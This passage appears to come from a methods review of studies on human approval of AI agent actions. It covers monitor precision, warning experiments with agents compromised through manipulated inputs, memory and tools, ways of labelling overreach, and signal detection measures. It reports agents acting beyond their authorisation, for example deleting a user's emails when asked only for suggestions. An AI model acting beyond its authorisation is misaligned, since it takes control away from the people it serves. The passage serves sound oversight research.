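| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,458 | 208 | 95.5% |
| 10% | 892 | 375 | 70.4% |
| 1% | 89 | 413 | 17.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 416 | 2.1% |

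The monitor performs equally well in every row. Precision falls because legitimate requests become so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. With 1 unsafe request in 100, a person who investigated every alert would find four to five false alarms for each violation.

An alert is still informative at that prevalence, since it raises the probability of a violation from 1% to about 18%. That justifies a check but not an automatic refusal, so the alert should say "This action may break your instruction." The stronger wording, "This action breaks your instruction," would be false for more than four in five alerts. A study in which half the requests are unsafe could make the stronger wording look successful, because people who obeyed it without checking would usually be right.

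The absence of an alert is also informative. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a request that the monitor does not flag has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. But the monitor would miss about 11 of every 100 unsafe requests, and people who assumed that unflagged requests were safe would approve those 11.

Designers must also decide what to show when the monitor lacks evidence. It returned "unknown" for 6 of the violations and 2 of the legitimate requests. Showing these cases as alerts would raise the detection rate to 94.2% and the false-alarm rate to 5.8%, and reduce precision at 1% prevalence to 14.0%. Designers could instead use a separate message to identify the missing evidence, so that people do not mistake a gap in the record for a suspected violation.

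These calculations depend heavily on five false alarms. Even if the 120 legitimate requests were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1.4% to 9.5%, so precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 40% down to 9%. The uncertainty is greater still because Hossain and colleagues built the requests from 24 templates, with five scripted variants of each. Estimating how a detector would perform when violations are rare requires a large and varied set of legitimate actions.

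A detector's accuracy also depends on what it compares an action with. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own restrictions, the monitor detected only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. False alarms rose from 5 to 15 of 120. For these violations, the likelihood ratio fell from about 21 to 3. At 1% prevalence, a ratio of 3 would mean that only about 3% of warnings were correct. A system that warns about sensitive actions without checking what the user authorised may therefore produce mostly false alarms.

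A detector can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two agents, blocking every action that the monitor flagged or marked as unknown. The number of runs with an attack that had unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed 4 fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Blocking prevented more legitimate tasks when the monitor had only part of the record, and the completion rate fell to 76.7%. A study of detector warnings could include automatic blocking as another condition, to test whether asking a person saves enough legitimate work to justify the unsafe actions that the person approves.

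### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings on people who were working with compromised agents. They built the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory (HAT-Lab), a simulated workplace with realistic documents, email and software files. Their 303 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each completed three of nine tasks:

- writing cover letters
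- choosing a job candidate
- preparing a medical report
- assessing a candidate's code
- researching a question on the web
- choosing a software library
- booking appointments and travel
- answering email
- comparing transport options

Every task contained an attack. Five attacks manipulated information that the agent read, three affected its memory and one altered a tool. The consequences ranged from a biased recommendation to a leak of private information. Participants received instructions about the work but were not told about the attacks in advance.

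Each participant had one of three types of warning.

| Warning | When it appeared | Reported noticing something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Interactive alert | After suspicious output, stopping the task | 25.0% |

Only 24% of people in the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer, which fits the older findings on passive notices. The reminder gave people no more evidence about a particular reply than the disclaimer did, so the higher rate with the reminder suggests that a visible, repeated caution can make people more alert or more suspicious.

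The alert differed from the reminder in two ways. It interrupted people, and it appeared only when the output was suspicious, so its appearance was evidence of a problem. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but adding a condition that interrupts people after every reply would help. The alert's advantage over the reminder is also uncertain. Even if every task were an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 points lower to 14 points higher with the alert.

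The alert seemed to help more when people could check the output easily. For cover letters, the noticing rate was 40% with the alert and 6.3% with the disclaimer, and for web research it was 50% and 9.8%. The rates were 15% and 7.9% for transport, and 15% and 9.3% for email. Li and colleagues suggest that transport and email took more effort to verify. The same people did the cover letter and transport tasks, and another group did web research and email, so differences between participants cannot explain the contrast within each pair. But judging by the percentages, probably only about 20 people did each task in the alert condition, and the tasks differed in other ways.

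### What noticing measures

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The study did not count approvals or denials of the harmful actions. A participant could answer "unsure" and still have allowed the action, or answer "yes" because they had just seen an alert that the output was suspicious.

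Li and colleagues also asked people to describe what seemed wrong, which is a stricter test. Correct descriptions rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. In one passage, they call these figures perception rates, but the figures match the measure of correct identification used elsewhere in the paper. The descriptions are better evidence that people understood the problem, although some people may have repeated information from the alert.

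Every task contained an attack, so the study cannot show how often a warning would make people suspicious of normal output. A warning that led everyone to report a problem every time would have scored 100%. The study also had no group without a warning, so the effect of the disclaimer is unknown.

The questionnaire could have influenced later answers. In the published example, participants report whether they noticed anything unusual, then learn about the manipulation and say how serious it is. Participants who then answered the first question again about another task would have had good reason to suspect a second attack. A safer order would be to ask whether they noticed anything unusual in each of the three tasks before revealing any manipulation.

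The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues state that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results table lists 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303. The appendices describe how the researchers grouped the tasks and why they excluded 26 other people, but neither description explains the discrepancy.

The reported percentages fit the second set if they are shares of tasks. At three tasks each, 183, 60 and 60 people would complete 549, 180 and 180 tasks. Counts of 47, 36 and 45 then give 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0%. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the overall rate in the paper. The 8.6% therefore appears to be a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Another table lists 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one task.

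Random assignment with equal chances would almost never place 183 of 303 people in one group. The researchers might have planned unequal random groups, which would still allow a fair comparison, or they might have added people to one condition later, as Yan did, which would make the comparison less reliable. Without an explanation for the unequal groups, the increase from 8.6% to 25.0% is weaker evidence than a clearly documented random experiment would provide.

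### Warnings and trust

Some HAT-Lab participants treated a warning as a sign that the system was safe. Among participants who missed the attacks, those shown reminders or alerts reported increased trust more often than those shown the disclaimer. One IT professional wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". If warnings generally have this effect, they could make people check less carefully when the agent has deceived them.

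The comparison does not show that the warnings caused the increase, because it includes only people who failed to notice an attack. People who noticed one trusted AI less before the study, averaging 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96 for the others. If a warning helps the more sceptical people notice an attack, those who still miss it will have been more trusting from the start. Comparing changes in trust for everyone assigned to each warning, whether or not they noticed an attack, would avoid this problem if the assignment was random.

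Li and colleagues also argue that people valued the interruption as protection. But within the alert group, people who missed the attacks, and whom the alert had therefore failed to help, rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96). They also cite willingness to recommend the system, but the questionnaire asked whether people would recommend the experiment to raise awareness of AI safety. Someone could do so and still dislike such alerts at work.

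Behaviour would be a better test of false reassurance. Researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without a detector and include some unsafe requests that the detector misses, so that both groups see those requests without an alert. If the detector group approved more of them, people would probably be treating the absence of an alert as a reason to stop checking.

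## Deciding which approvals were mistakes

Researchers decide which requests count as unsafe before any participant arrives, and the unsafe approval rate depends on that decision. The auditor request is easy to classify because the user wrote "summary totals only" and the file held raw rows. Many requests are harder, and two researchers who classify them differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same approvals.

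### Task, preference and harm

Researchers can judge an approval by three standards. By the task standard, it was a mistake if the action went beyond what the user had asked the agent to do. By the preference standard, it was a mistake if this particular user would not have wanted the action had they understood it. By the harm standard, it was a mistake if the action did damage, such as losing files or exposing private information.

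*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the standards conflict. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. The agent exceeded its task but did no damage, and another user might have welcomed the help.

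| Action | Beyond the task? | Against the user's preference? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete promotions when asked only for suggestions | Yes | Depends on the user | No |
| Call the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight | Yes | For most people, probably not | No |
| Give a tax service the Social Security number it needs | No | For many people, yes | Usually not |
| Delete a folder the user named, which holds the only copy of a contract | No | Yes, once the user knows | Yes |
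| Send raw invoice rows after "summary totals only" | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

A study that counts an approval as a mistake only when the action is harmful would miss many approvals of actions that exceed the task. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on matched tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action was harmful. The agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was harmless. People are therefore likely to see approval prompts for both harmful and harmless unauthorised actions.

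The task standard is easier to apply than the others, since a researcher can write it down in advance and use it for every participant. Zhang and colleagues also defend it on principle, citing the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person and exceeds their authority has breached the relationship, whatever the result. But an approval prompt weakens that argument, because pressing "Allow" gives the permission that was missing. If Emily's agent had asked before deleting the promotions and she had agreed, it would have done nothing wrong. Approving an unrequested action is clearly a mistake only if the person misunderstood it, overlooked something or would not have wanted it. The benchmark avoids this difficulty because its simulated user refuses every proposal outside the authorisation, but real users sometimes approve such proposals.

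Under the harm standard, a careless approval can count as correct by luck. Someone who approves deleting a folder without looking inside has decided badly even if the folder is empty, so researchers should judge the harm that the person could have foreseen. They must also choose how much weight to give each harm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigned a penalty of 50 to letting a forbidden action run and 1 to asking a person about a safe one. With those values, software that screened agent actions incurred the lowest total penalty by asking about almost everything. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed that result.

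Preferences are the hardest to observe. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue, so past approvals are weak evidence of what someone wants. A denial can also be unclear, because the person may be rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach.

### An experiment with three permission designs

Yan's August 2026 experiment with the simulated day treats the task and preference standards separately. None of the 113 participants worked in software, and all saw identical descriptions of the 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach. Participants were not told which actions were required and which were overreach.

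One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the requests that an automatic reviewer forwarded to them. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

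| Outcome | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions that ran | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs, so the weaker protection under standing rules was not offset by allowing useful work that the other designs blocked.

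Most of the rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. Both actions involving private information in the simulated day were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. They could not know that "never" would have blocked only overreach that day.

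The saving in effort was also uncertain. People with standing rules spent an estimated 12.9 seconds less than those who judged every action, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. The designs differed in the number of prompts, the timing of decisions and the use of rules, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each difference.

### When participants' own rules select the prompts

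The approval rate at the prompts was 66.8% with standing rules and 40.3% with per-action approval, but this gap is not a randomised effect, because each person's rules decided which requests reached them. This selection can create a gap even when both groups are equally willing to approve. For example, suppose two groups of ten people each have four who would refuse a certain request and six who would approve it. In the group where everyone sees the request, the approval rate is 60%. In the other group, three of the four refusers write a "never" rule and see no prompt, so six of the remaining seven people approve, a rate of 86%.

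Although random assignment makes whole groups comparable at the start, it does not make everyone in one group comparable with a subset of the other that formed afterwards. Yan also fitted a model that balanced the actions and their order, and a gap of 26.4 points remained, but balancing the actions does not supply the missing decisions of people who saw no prompt.

Based on the published counts, the missing prompts cannot explain the whole gap in approval rates, assuming that extra prompts would not have changed participants' other decisions. If participants had been asked about the 46 overreach actions that their rules settled and had approved them all, their overall approval rate would have been 73.1%. If they had denied all 46, it would have been 54.3%, which is still 14 points above the rate for per-action approval. That 14-point difference is uncertain, though, because the interval around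 Yan's main estimate extends 12 points in each direction.

Yan's main result avoids this selection by counting all seven overreach actions for every participant. But it measures how much overreach each design lets through, not how people respond to a prompt. To study those responses, a researcher could ask participants at the end of the session what they would have decided about each action that their rules had handled.

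Recruitment caused a separate problem, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules came from a later round that placed everyone in that condition. These later recruits did not create the result, which also appeared in the initial randomised sample of 94 people after exclusions. In that sample, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval from 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automatic review (4.4 to 33.5).

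The initial sample was split unevenly, with 34 people in per-action approval, 44 in automatic review and only 16 in standing rules. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 600 studies, and Yan does not explain it. The application may have used unequal chances, which would be harmless. Alternatively, more people may have quit when asked to write rules. The analysis includes only complete submissions, so those it covers could then differ from those who left. The number of people who started each condition would help to distinguish these explanations.

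### Whether the airport call was an error

Approval varied widely among the seven overreach actions. The figures for standing rules cover only the 23 to 31 people who saw each prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
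| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

By the task standard, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action made a mistake about the airport call, and 7 made one about the public post. These mistakes are hard to treat alike, because a public post tells strangers that the user is away, while a call to confirm a flight serves the trip and has no downside. The introduction had also told participants that the assistant would get them to the airport and wrap up their trip plans, which someone could reasonably read as covering a check on the flight. The approvals are better evidence that most people welcomed the call, or saw no reason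 to object, than that they missed a problem.

Leaving the call out changes the share of overreach that people let through more than it changes the difference between designs. The share falls from 40.3% to 32.4% for people who judged every action. With standing rules, it falls from 60.4% to between 54% and 56%, depending on how many people's rules let the call run automatically. The gap becomes 21 to 23 points, slightly larger than before. Yan's comparison of designs therefore does not depend on the disputed label, but a claim that people wrongly approve 40% of overreach would depend on it heavily, since nearly a third of those approvals were for the call.

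Before the simulated day, Yan also asked participants whether they would want an assistant to act automatically, ask first or never act in eight situations. These covered the other six overreach actions but nothing like the call. In the group with standing rules, participants received 56 overreach requests for which they had answered "never" to the matching question, and they approved 24 of them. These approvals are stronger candidates for mistakes.

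Even so, some approvals may have been changes of mind. The wording may also have mattered, because the early questions stated that the user had not asked for the purchase, post or deletion, and the action descriptions in the prompts left this out. A person who saw "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" had to remember that they had never requested one. A study comparing preferences with decisions should describe the action in the same words both times, or deliberately vary whether the description says that the user had not asked for it.

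At the end, Yan showed participants the actions that had run and asked whether each was fine or unwanted, or whether they were unsure. The answers would be directly relevant to the airport call, but the paper does not report them. Such a review also has limits, because people may defend a choice they have just made, and a list of completed actions leaves out useful ones they wrongly refused.

### How far preferences differ

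In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences were similar enough for a single answer key to work for some kinds of data, but not for others. They recruited 205 people, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to train an imagined personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions on subjects such as travel, health and finance, choosing for each kind of data whether to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the assistant did not need.

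Wu and colleagues decided what was necessary by listing the data each tool required. By that standard, no participant answered every request correctly. People often withheld necessary data, including a child's name (65.1% of requests), passport information (54.0%) and a Social Security number (46.3%). The researchers call this under-permissioning, but they also conclude that many of the refusals were deliberate. Over a third of the people who withheld the Social Security number had already named finance as an area of privacy concern. They may have wanted to refuse even if that stopped the assistant from finishing the task.

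Participants disagreed more about some types of data than others. For account credentials, the standard deviation of their choices was 0.498, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a choice between sharing and withholding, which implies a split of roughly 45 to 55. For music listening history it was 0.125, which implies that about 98% chose the same way. A single label could therefore describe nearly everyone's preference about listening history but would be wrong for almost half the participants on account credentials.

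Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data they thought the assistant would need. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Better information might have prevented many of the approvals based on a false belief. It would probably help less with the others, because those people already knew the assistant didn't need the data.

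These choices were about imaginary data, and participants may have been more cautious than usual because the study began with questions about privacy and attached a warning to every permission question. Their answers still varied enough that a preference standard needs each participant's own view. Predicting that view from other answers is a weaker substitute. The researchers' model predicted firm choices ("always" or "never") with 85.1% accuracy, so an answer key built from it would get about one in seven of them wrong.

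### Writing down the authorisation

The task standard is usually the most practical choice for the main result, with each person's preferences and the severity of harm reported beside it. It needs a written authorisation that someone other than the researcher can apply. Zhang and colleagues use an "authorization contract", which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the actions that fall outside it.

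A label is easier to defend when it is based on specific words in the instruction. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect limits during authorised attempts to find security flaws. For each task, graders used a rubric that linked every prohibition to a clause the agent had seen. In one task, the agent checks whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, because the client requested that test, but it may not reassign the ticket to itself, because the instructions say to avoid changing ticket ownership.

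In approval studies, this method distinguishes two kinds of action that are both called "overreach". Sending raw invoice rows breaks an explicit limit, while the airport call was neither requested nor ruled out. Researchers should label forbidden and merely unrequested actions separately, because approving a merely unrequested action is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

It is harder to decide how much of the authorisation participants should see. Qu and colleagues gave agents pairs of prompts identical except for a block of text stating the permitted scope. With one combination of product and model, the rate of overstepping was 0.0% with the block and 17.1% without it. They argue that agents given the block match their actions against its text instead of working out the limits. People might do something similar if a study placed a full list of permitted actions beside every request. Participants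 should therefore see the instruction a user would plausibly have written, while the raters use the detailed authorisation.

This arrangement is fair only if the instruction supports the label. A researcher can check this by giving some raters exactly what participants will see. If those raters cannot tell that an action is outside the task, a participant who approves it has not made an avoidable mistake.

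### Independent raters

Approval studies need independent judgements of whether each action belonged to the assigned task. In Yan's study, three annotators labelled 120 tools by what each could do and agreed closely, but that exercise did not test whether the 18 actions in the simulated day belonged to the task.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

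A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Related measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, handle larger groups of raters.

How much annotators agree depends partly on the question they are asked. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to mark where someone should intervene in a sequence of 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Annotators agreed much more in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where they chose from defined labels for an agent's thoughts or actions and could always see the definitions on screen. Three people labelled each of the 243 items and were unanimous on 165 (alpha = 0.742). The studies used different material, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

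Raters who are asked whether an action is "risky" may answer according to their own tolerance for risk. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 of 125 actions safe while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. This result is a reason to ask raters the narrower question of whether the user authorised the action, although simulated reviewers cannot show how much people would disagree.

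Raters should also work without clues to the expected answer. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), one annotator, the first author, could see episode codes whose endings revealed the correct label. The annotator reported not noticing them, but the paper still gives more weight to an independent annotator who saw neutral codes. Raters also need a chance to review their entries, since three mistaken key presses by the independent annotator reduced kappa from 0.921 to 0.791 in a set of 60 episodes.

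A second round of labelling can show whether disagreement comes from a vague rule or a difficult case. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) reports such a test with 75 items about compliance with regulations. Three co-authors first labelled the items without seeing the detailed conditions under which each rule applied. They then relabelled 35 of the 38 contested items after seeing those conditions. Afterwards, all three still rejected a language model's draft label for 5 of the 75 items. In the first round, two-thirds of the disagreements between the model and the most common human answer concerned whether a rule applied at all. Raters of agent actions may similarly disagree about whether an instruction applies to an action.

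### Matched requests and unclear cases

Even when the labels are correct, participants can score well for the wrong reason. In Yan's simulated day, both requests to read private information were overreach, so someone who refused every such request would have judged both correctly without considering the task. Including a required action that used private data would have exposed this strategy.

The most direct solution is to show the same action under two instructions. One participant sees that the user asked the agent to send the auditor "summary totals only", and another sees that the user asked for "the full invoice rows". The attachment contains the full rows both times. The action looks equally alarming in both versions, so a display that merely makes people wary of attachments will reduce approvals of both. Each participant should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal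 what the study is testing. Researchers can also vary harm separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, to find out whether people notice a broken instruction when it would do little harm.

Some requests will remain unclear even after careful labelling. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight items, four because the scenario contained no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. Removing such items makes sense when scoring a model against a fixed answer, but a study of approvals that removes them leaves out decisions that people using agents have to make. Turan's deliberately difficult set of 125 actions included 54 from what he calls the ambiguous middle, such as installing a software package.

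Researchers can keep these requests in a separate class. Before collecting data, they might decide, for example, that a request counts as unsafe or legitimate only if at least four of five raters agree, and is otherwise unclear. They would leave unclear requests out of both main approval rates and report them separately. They could then repeat the analysis twice, counting every unclear request first as unsafe and then as legitimate. If a different display does better in each analysis, the result depends on how the researchers treat unclear requests, and they should not conclude that one display is better.

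## Measuring judgement, caution, understanding and confidence

After labelling the requests, researchers need to measure more than the unsafe approval rate, because a display can lower that rate, even to zero, just by making people refuse more requests.

The unsafe approval rate doesn't show how often reviewers reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some correct and some in breach of one of the user's criteria. The researchers varied how much detail the models were given about the assistant's checking. The models rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when given no account of the checking and all of them when given the most detailed one. As the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for one model, but barely changed for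 two others. People may react differently, but a study of people that counted only missed errors would overlook any similar shift.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of item from how readily they give one of the two answers. Psychologists first used it to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes later uses in memory research, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

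In an approval study, signal detection theory assumes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion. Unsafe requests arouse more on average, but some legitimate requests look more suspicious than some unsafe ones. The person denies a request when their suspicion passes a cutoff. Denying an unsafe request is a hit, and denying a legitimate one is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is 1 minus the unsafe approval rate, and the false-alarm rate *F* is 1 minus the legitimate approval rate.

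Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for unsafe and for legitimate requests, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. The value of *c* is positive when they lean towards approving and negative when they lean towards denying. Someone who denies 95% of unsafe requests and 95% of legitimate ones has an unsafe approval rate of only 5%, but that low rate comes entirely from caution, because their d′ is 0 and their *c* is −1.64.

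In the Cumulative Consent Ledger study, participants who saw the chronological log denied 67.5% of unsafe requests and 12.5% of legitimate ones:

d′ = 0.45 − (−1.15) = 1.60

*c* = −½ × (0.45 − 1.15) = 0.35

The same calculation for all four displays, using the counts that Hossain and colleagues published, gives:

| Display | Unsafe requests denied | Legitimate requests denied | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
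| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact-action prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The Ledger group was better than the log group at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and was also more inclined to refuse. All four groups still leaned towards approving, although half of the requests were unsafe.

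If the theory's assumptions hold, these d′ values mean that a person shown one unsafe and one legitimate request side by side would pick out the unsafe one about 87% of the time with the log and 90% with the Ledger.

### Better judgement or greater caution

To estimate how much of the Ledger's advantage came from better judgement, a researcher can compare the displays at the same legitimate approval rate. Suppose the Ledger group had kept its d′ of 1.77 but denied only 12.5% of legitimate requests, as the log group did. The theory predicts that it would then have approved 26.7% of unsafe requests. The log group approved 32.5%, and the Ledger group actually approved 24.2%. By this estimate, better judgement accounts for about 5.8 of the 8.3 percentage points between the two groups, and greater caution for the other 2.5. Better judgement also accounts for about 20 of the 31 points between the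 conventional prompt and the Ledger.

With only 20 people per display, chance could have produced the whole difference between the log and the Ledger. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.69 for the difference in d′, and from about −0.42 to 0.10 for the difference in *c*. The true uncertainty is greater because each person made 12 decisions, and decisions by the same person aren't independent.

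A fall in *c* does not always mean that people refuse more legitimate work. Suppose a new display makes unsafe requests look more suspicious but doesn't change how people treat legitimate ones. The midpoint between the average suspiciousness of the two kinds of request moves up while the cutoff stays the same, so *c* falls by half the rise in d′. Slightly more than half of the fall in *c* between the log and the Ledger comes from this effect. Researchers should therefore report the false-alarm rate beside *c*.

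Sensitivity also depends on both the person and the display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available from whether the overseer can notice them. Adding a missing step to a log makes a cue available, and highlighting that step makes it easier to notice. Either change could raise d′, so researchers need an information-matched control to separate their effects.

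Some designs move the criterion with no clear change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, analysed judgements from 290 people about whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of four AI aids. Three aids recommended an answer, and the fourth only helped people explore the evidence. The recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, so people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The aids had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the subject had a higher d′, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. A verdict on an approval card might likewise change how much evidence people demand without helping them judge it.

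### Pooled rates and short studies

The d′ values for the four displays are calculated by pooling the decisions of everyone in a group. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend this only for people with similar sensitivity and similar bias. For example, a lenient person who denies 50% of unsafe requests and 2% of legitimate ones has a d′ of 2, and so does a strict person who denies 98% and 50%. Together they deny 74% and 26%, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. A display that made people more alike in their caution could therefore raise the pooled d′ without improving anyone's judgement.

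Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but needs many requests per person. Each participant in the Ledger study judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests. If everyone in the Ledger group had the same 14.2% chance of denying a legitimate request, about 40% of them would deny none of the six. Their false-alarm rate would be 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity, so their d′ would have no usable value.

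A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of requests of each kind. With six requests of each kind, someone who makes no mistakes has a hit rate of 6.5/7, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/7 and a d′ of 2.93. With 20 of each kind, perfect performance gives a d′ of 3.96. Corrected scores from studies with different numbers of requests are therefore not directly comparable.

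A better approach is to fit one statistical model to every decision and let people differ within it:

*z*(probability of denial) = −*c* + d′ × *u*

Here *u* is ½ for an unsafe request and −½ for a legitimate one, and both *c* and d′ can vary with the display and the person. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses a model of this type to compare students with and without dyslexia. An overall difference between the groups meant that they used different criteria. If the gap between correctly and incorrectly spelled words differed between the groups, one group was better at telling correct spellings from incorrect ones. For approvals, the corresponding terms would estimate how the display changes caution and discrimination, each with its own interval.

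The theory also assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for unsafe and legitimate requests. Otherwise, d′ is not independent of caution. In agent studies, unsafe requests probably vary more than legitimate ones, because some violations are obvious and others take investigation to find. With the Ledger, participants approved 7 of 40 requests that were recognisable as unsafe from the call alone (17.5%) and 22 of 80 that were recognisable only from earlier steps (27.5%). With the log, they approved 10 of 40 (25%) and 29 of 80 (36%).

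A researcher can test the assumption of equal spread with confidence ratings, but not with approvals and denials alone. The researcher combines each decision with its rating to form a scale from "certain to approve" to "certain to deny", then calculates *H* and *F* for a cutoff at each point. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) should give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal and less than 1 if unsafe requests vary more.

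### Weighing unsafe approvals against refusals

Whether a team should adopt the Ledger also depends on how many requests of each kind people see and how serious each mistake is, so even precise estimates of d′ and *c* are not enough to decide.

If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the study, they would approve 3.3 of the unsafe requests and refuse 123.8 of the legitimate ones with the log. With the Ledger, they would approve 2.4 and refuse 140.3. The Ledger would prevent about 0.8 unsafe approvals and add 16.5 wrongful refusals, so it would reduce total harm only if an unsafe approval did at least about 20 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

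For any prevalence *p*, the break-even point is:

cost of unsafe approval / cost of wrongful refusal = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (rise in wrongful refusals / fall in unsafe approvals)

The last term is 0.2, which is the 1.7-percentage-point rise in refusals of legitimate requests divided by the 8.3-point fall in approvals of unsafe ones.

| Prevalence | Unsafe approvals prevented per 1,000 requests | Extra wrongful refusals | Break-even cost ratio |
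|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.7 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 16.7 | 200 |

When half of requests are unsafe, as in the study, the Ledger is worthwhile even if an unsafe approval does less harm than a wrongful refusal. When only 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, an unsafe approval has to do 200 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal for the Ledger to be worthwhile. The calculations in the table assume that people behave identically in every row, which is unlikely, because people who rarely meet an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

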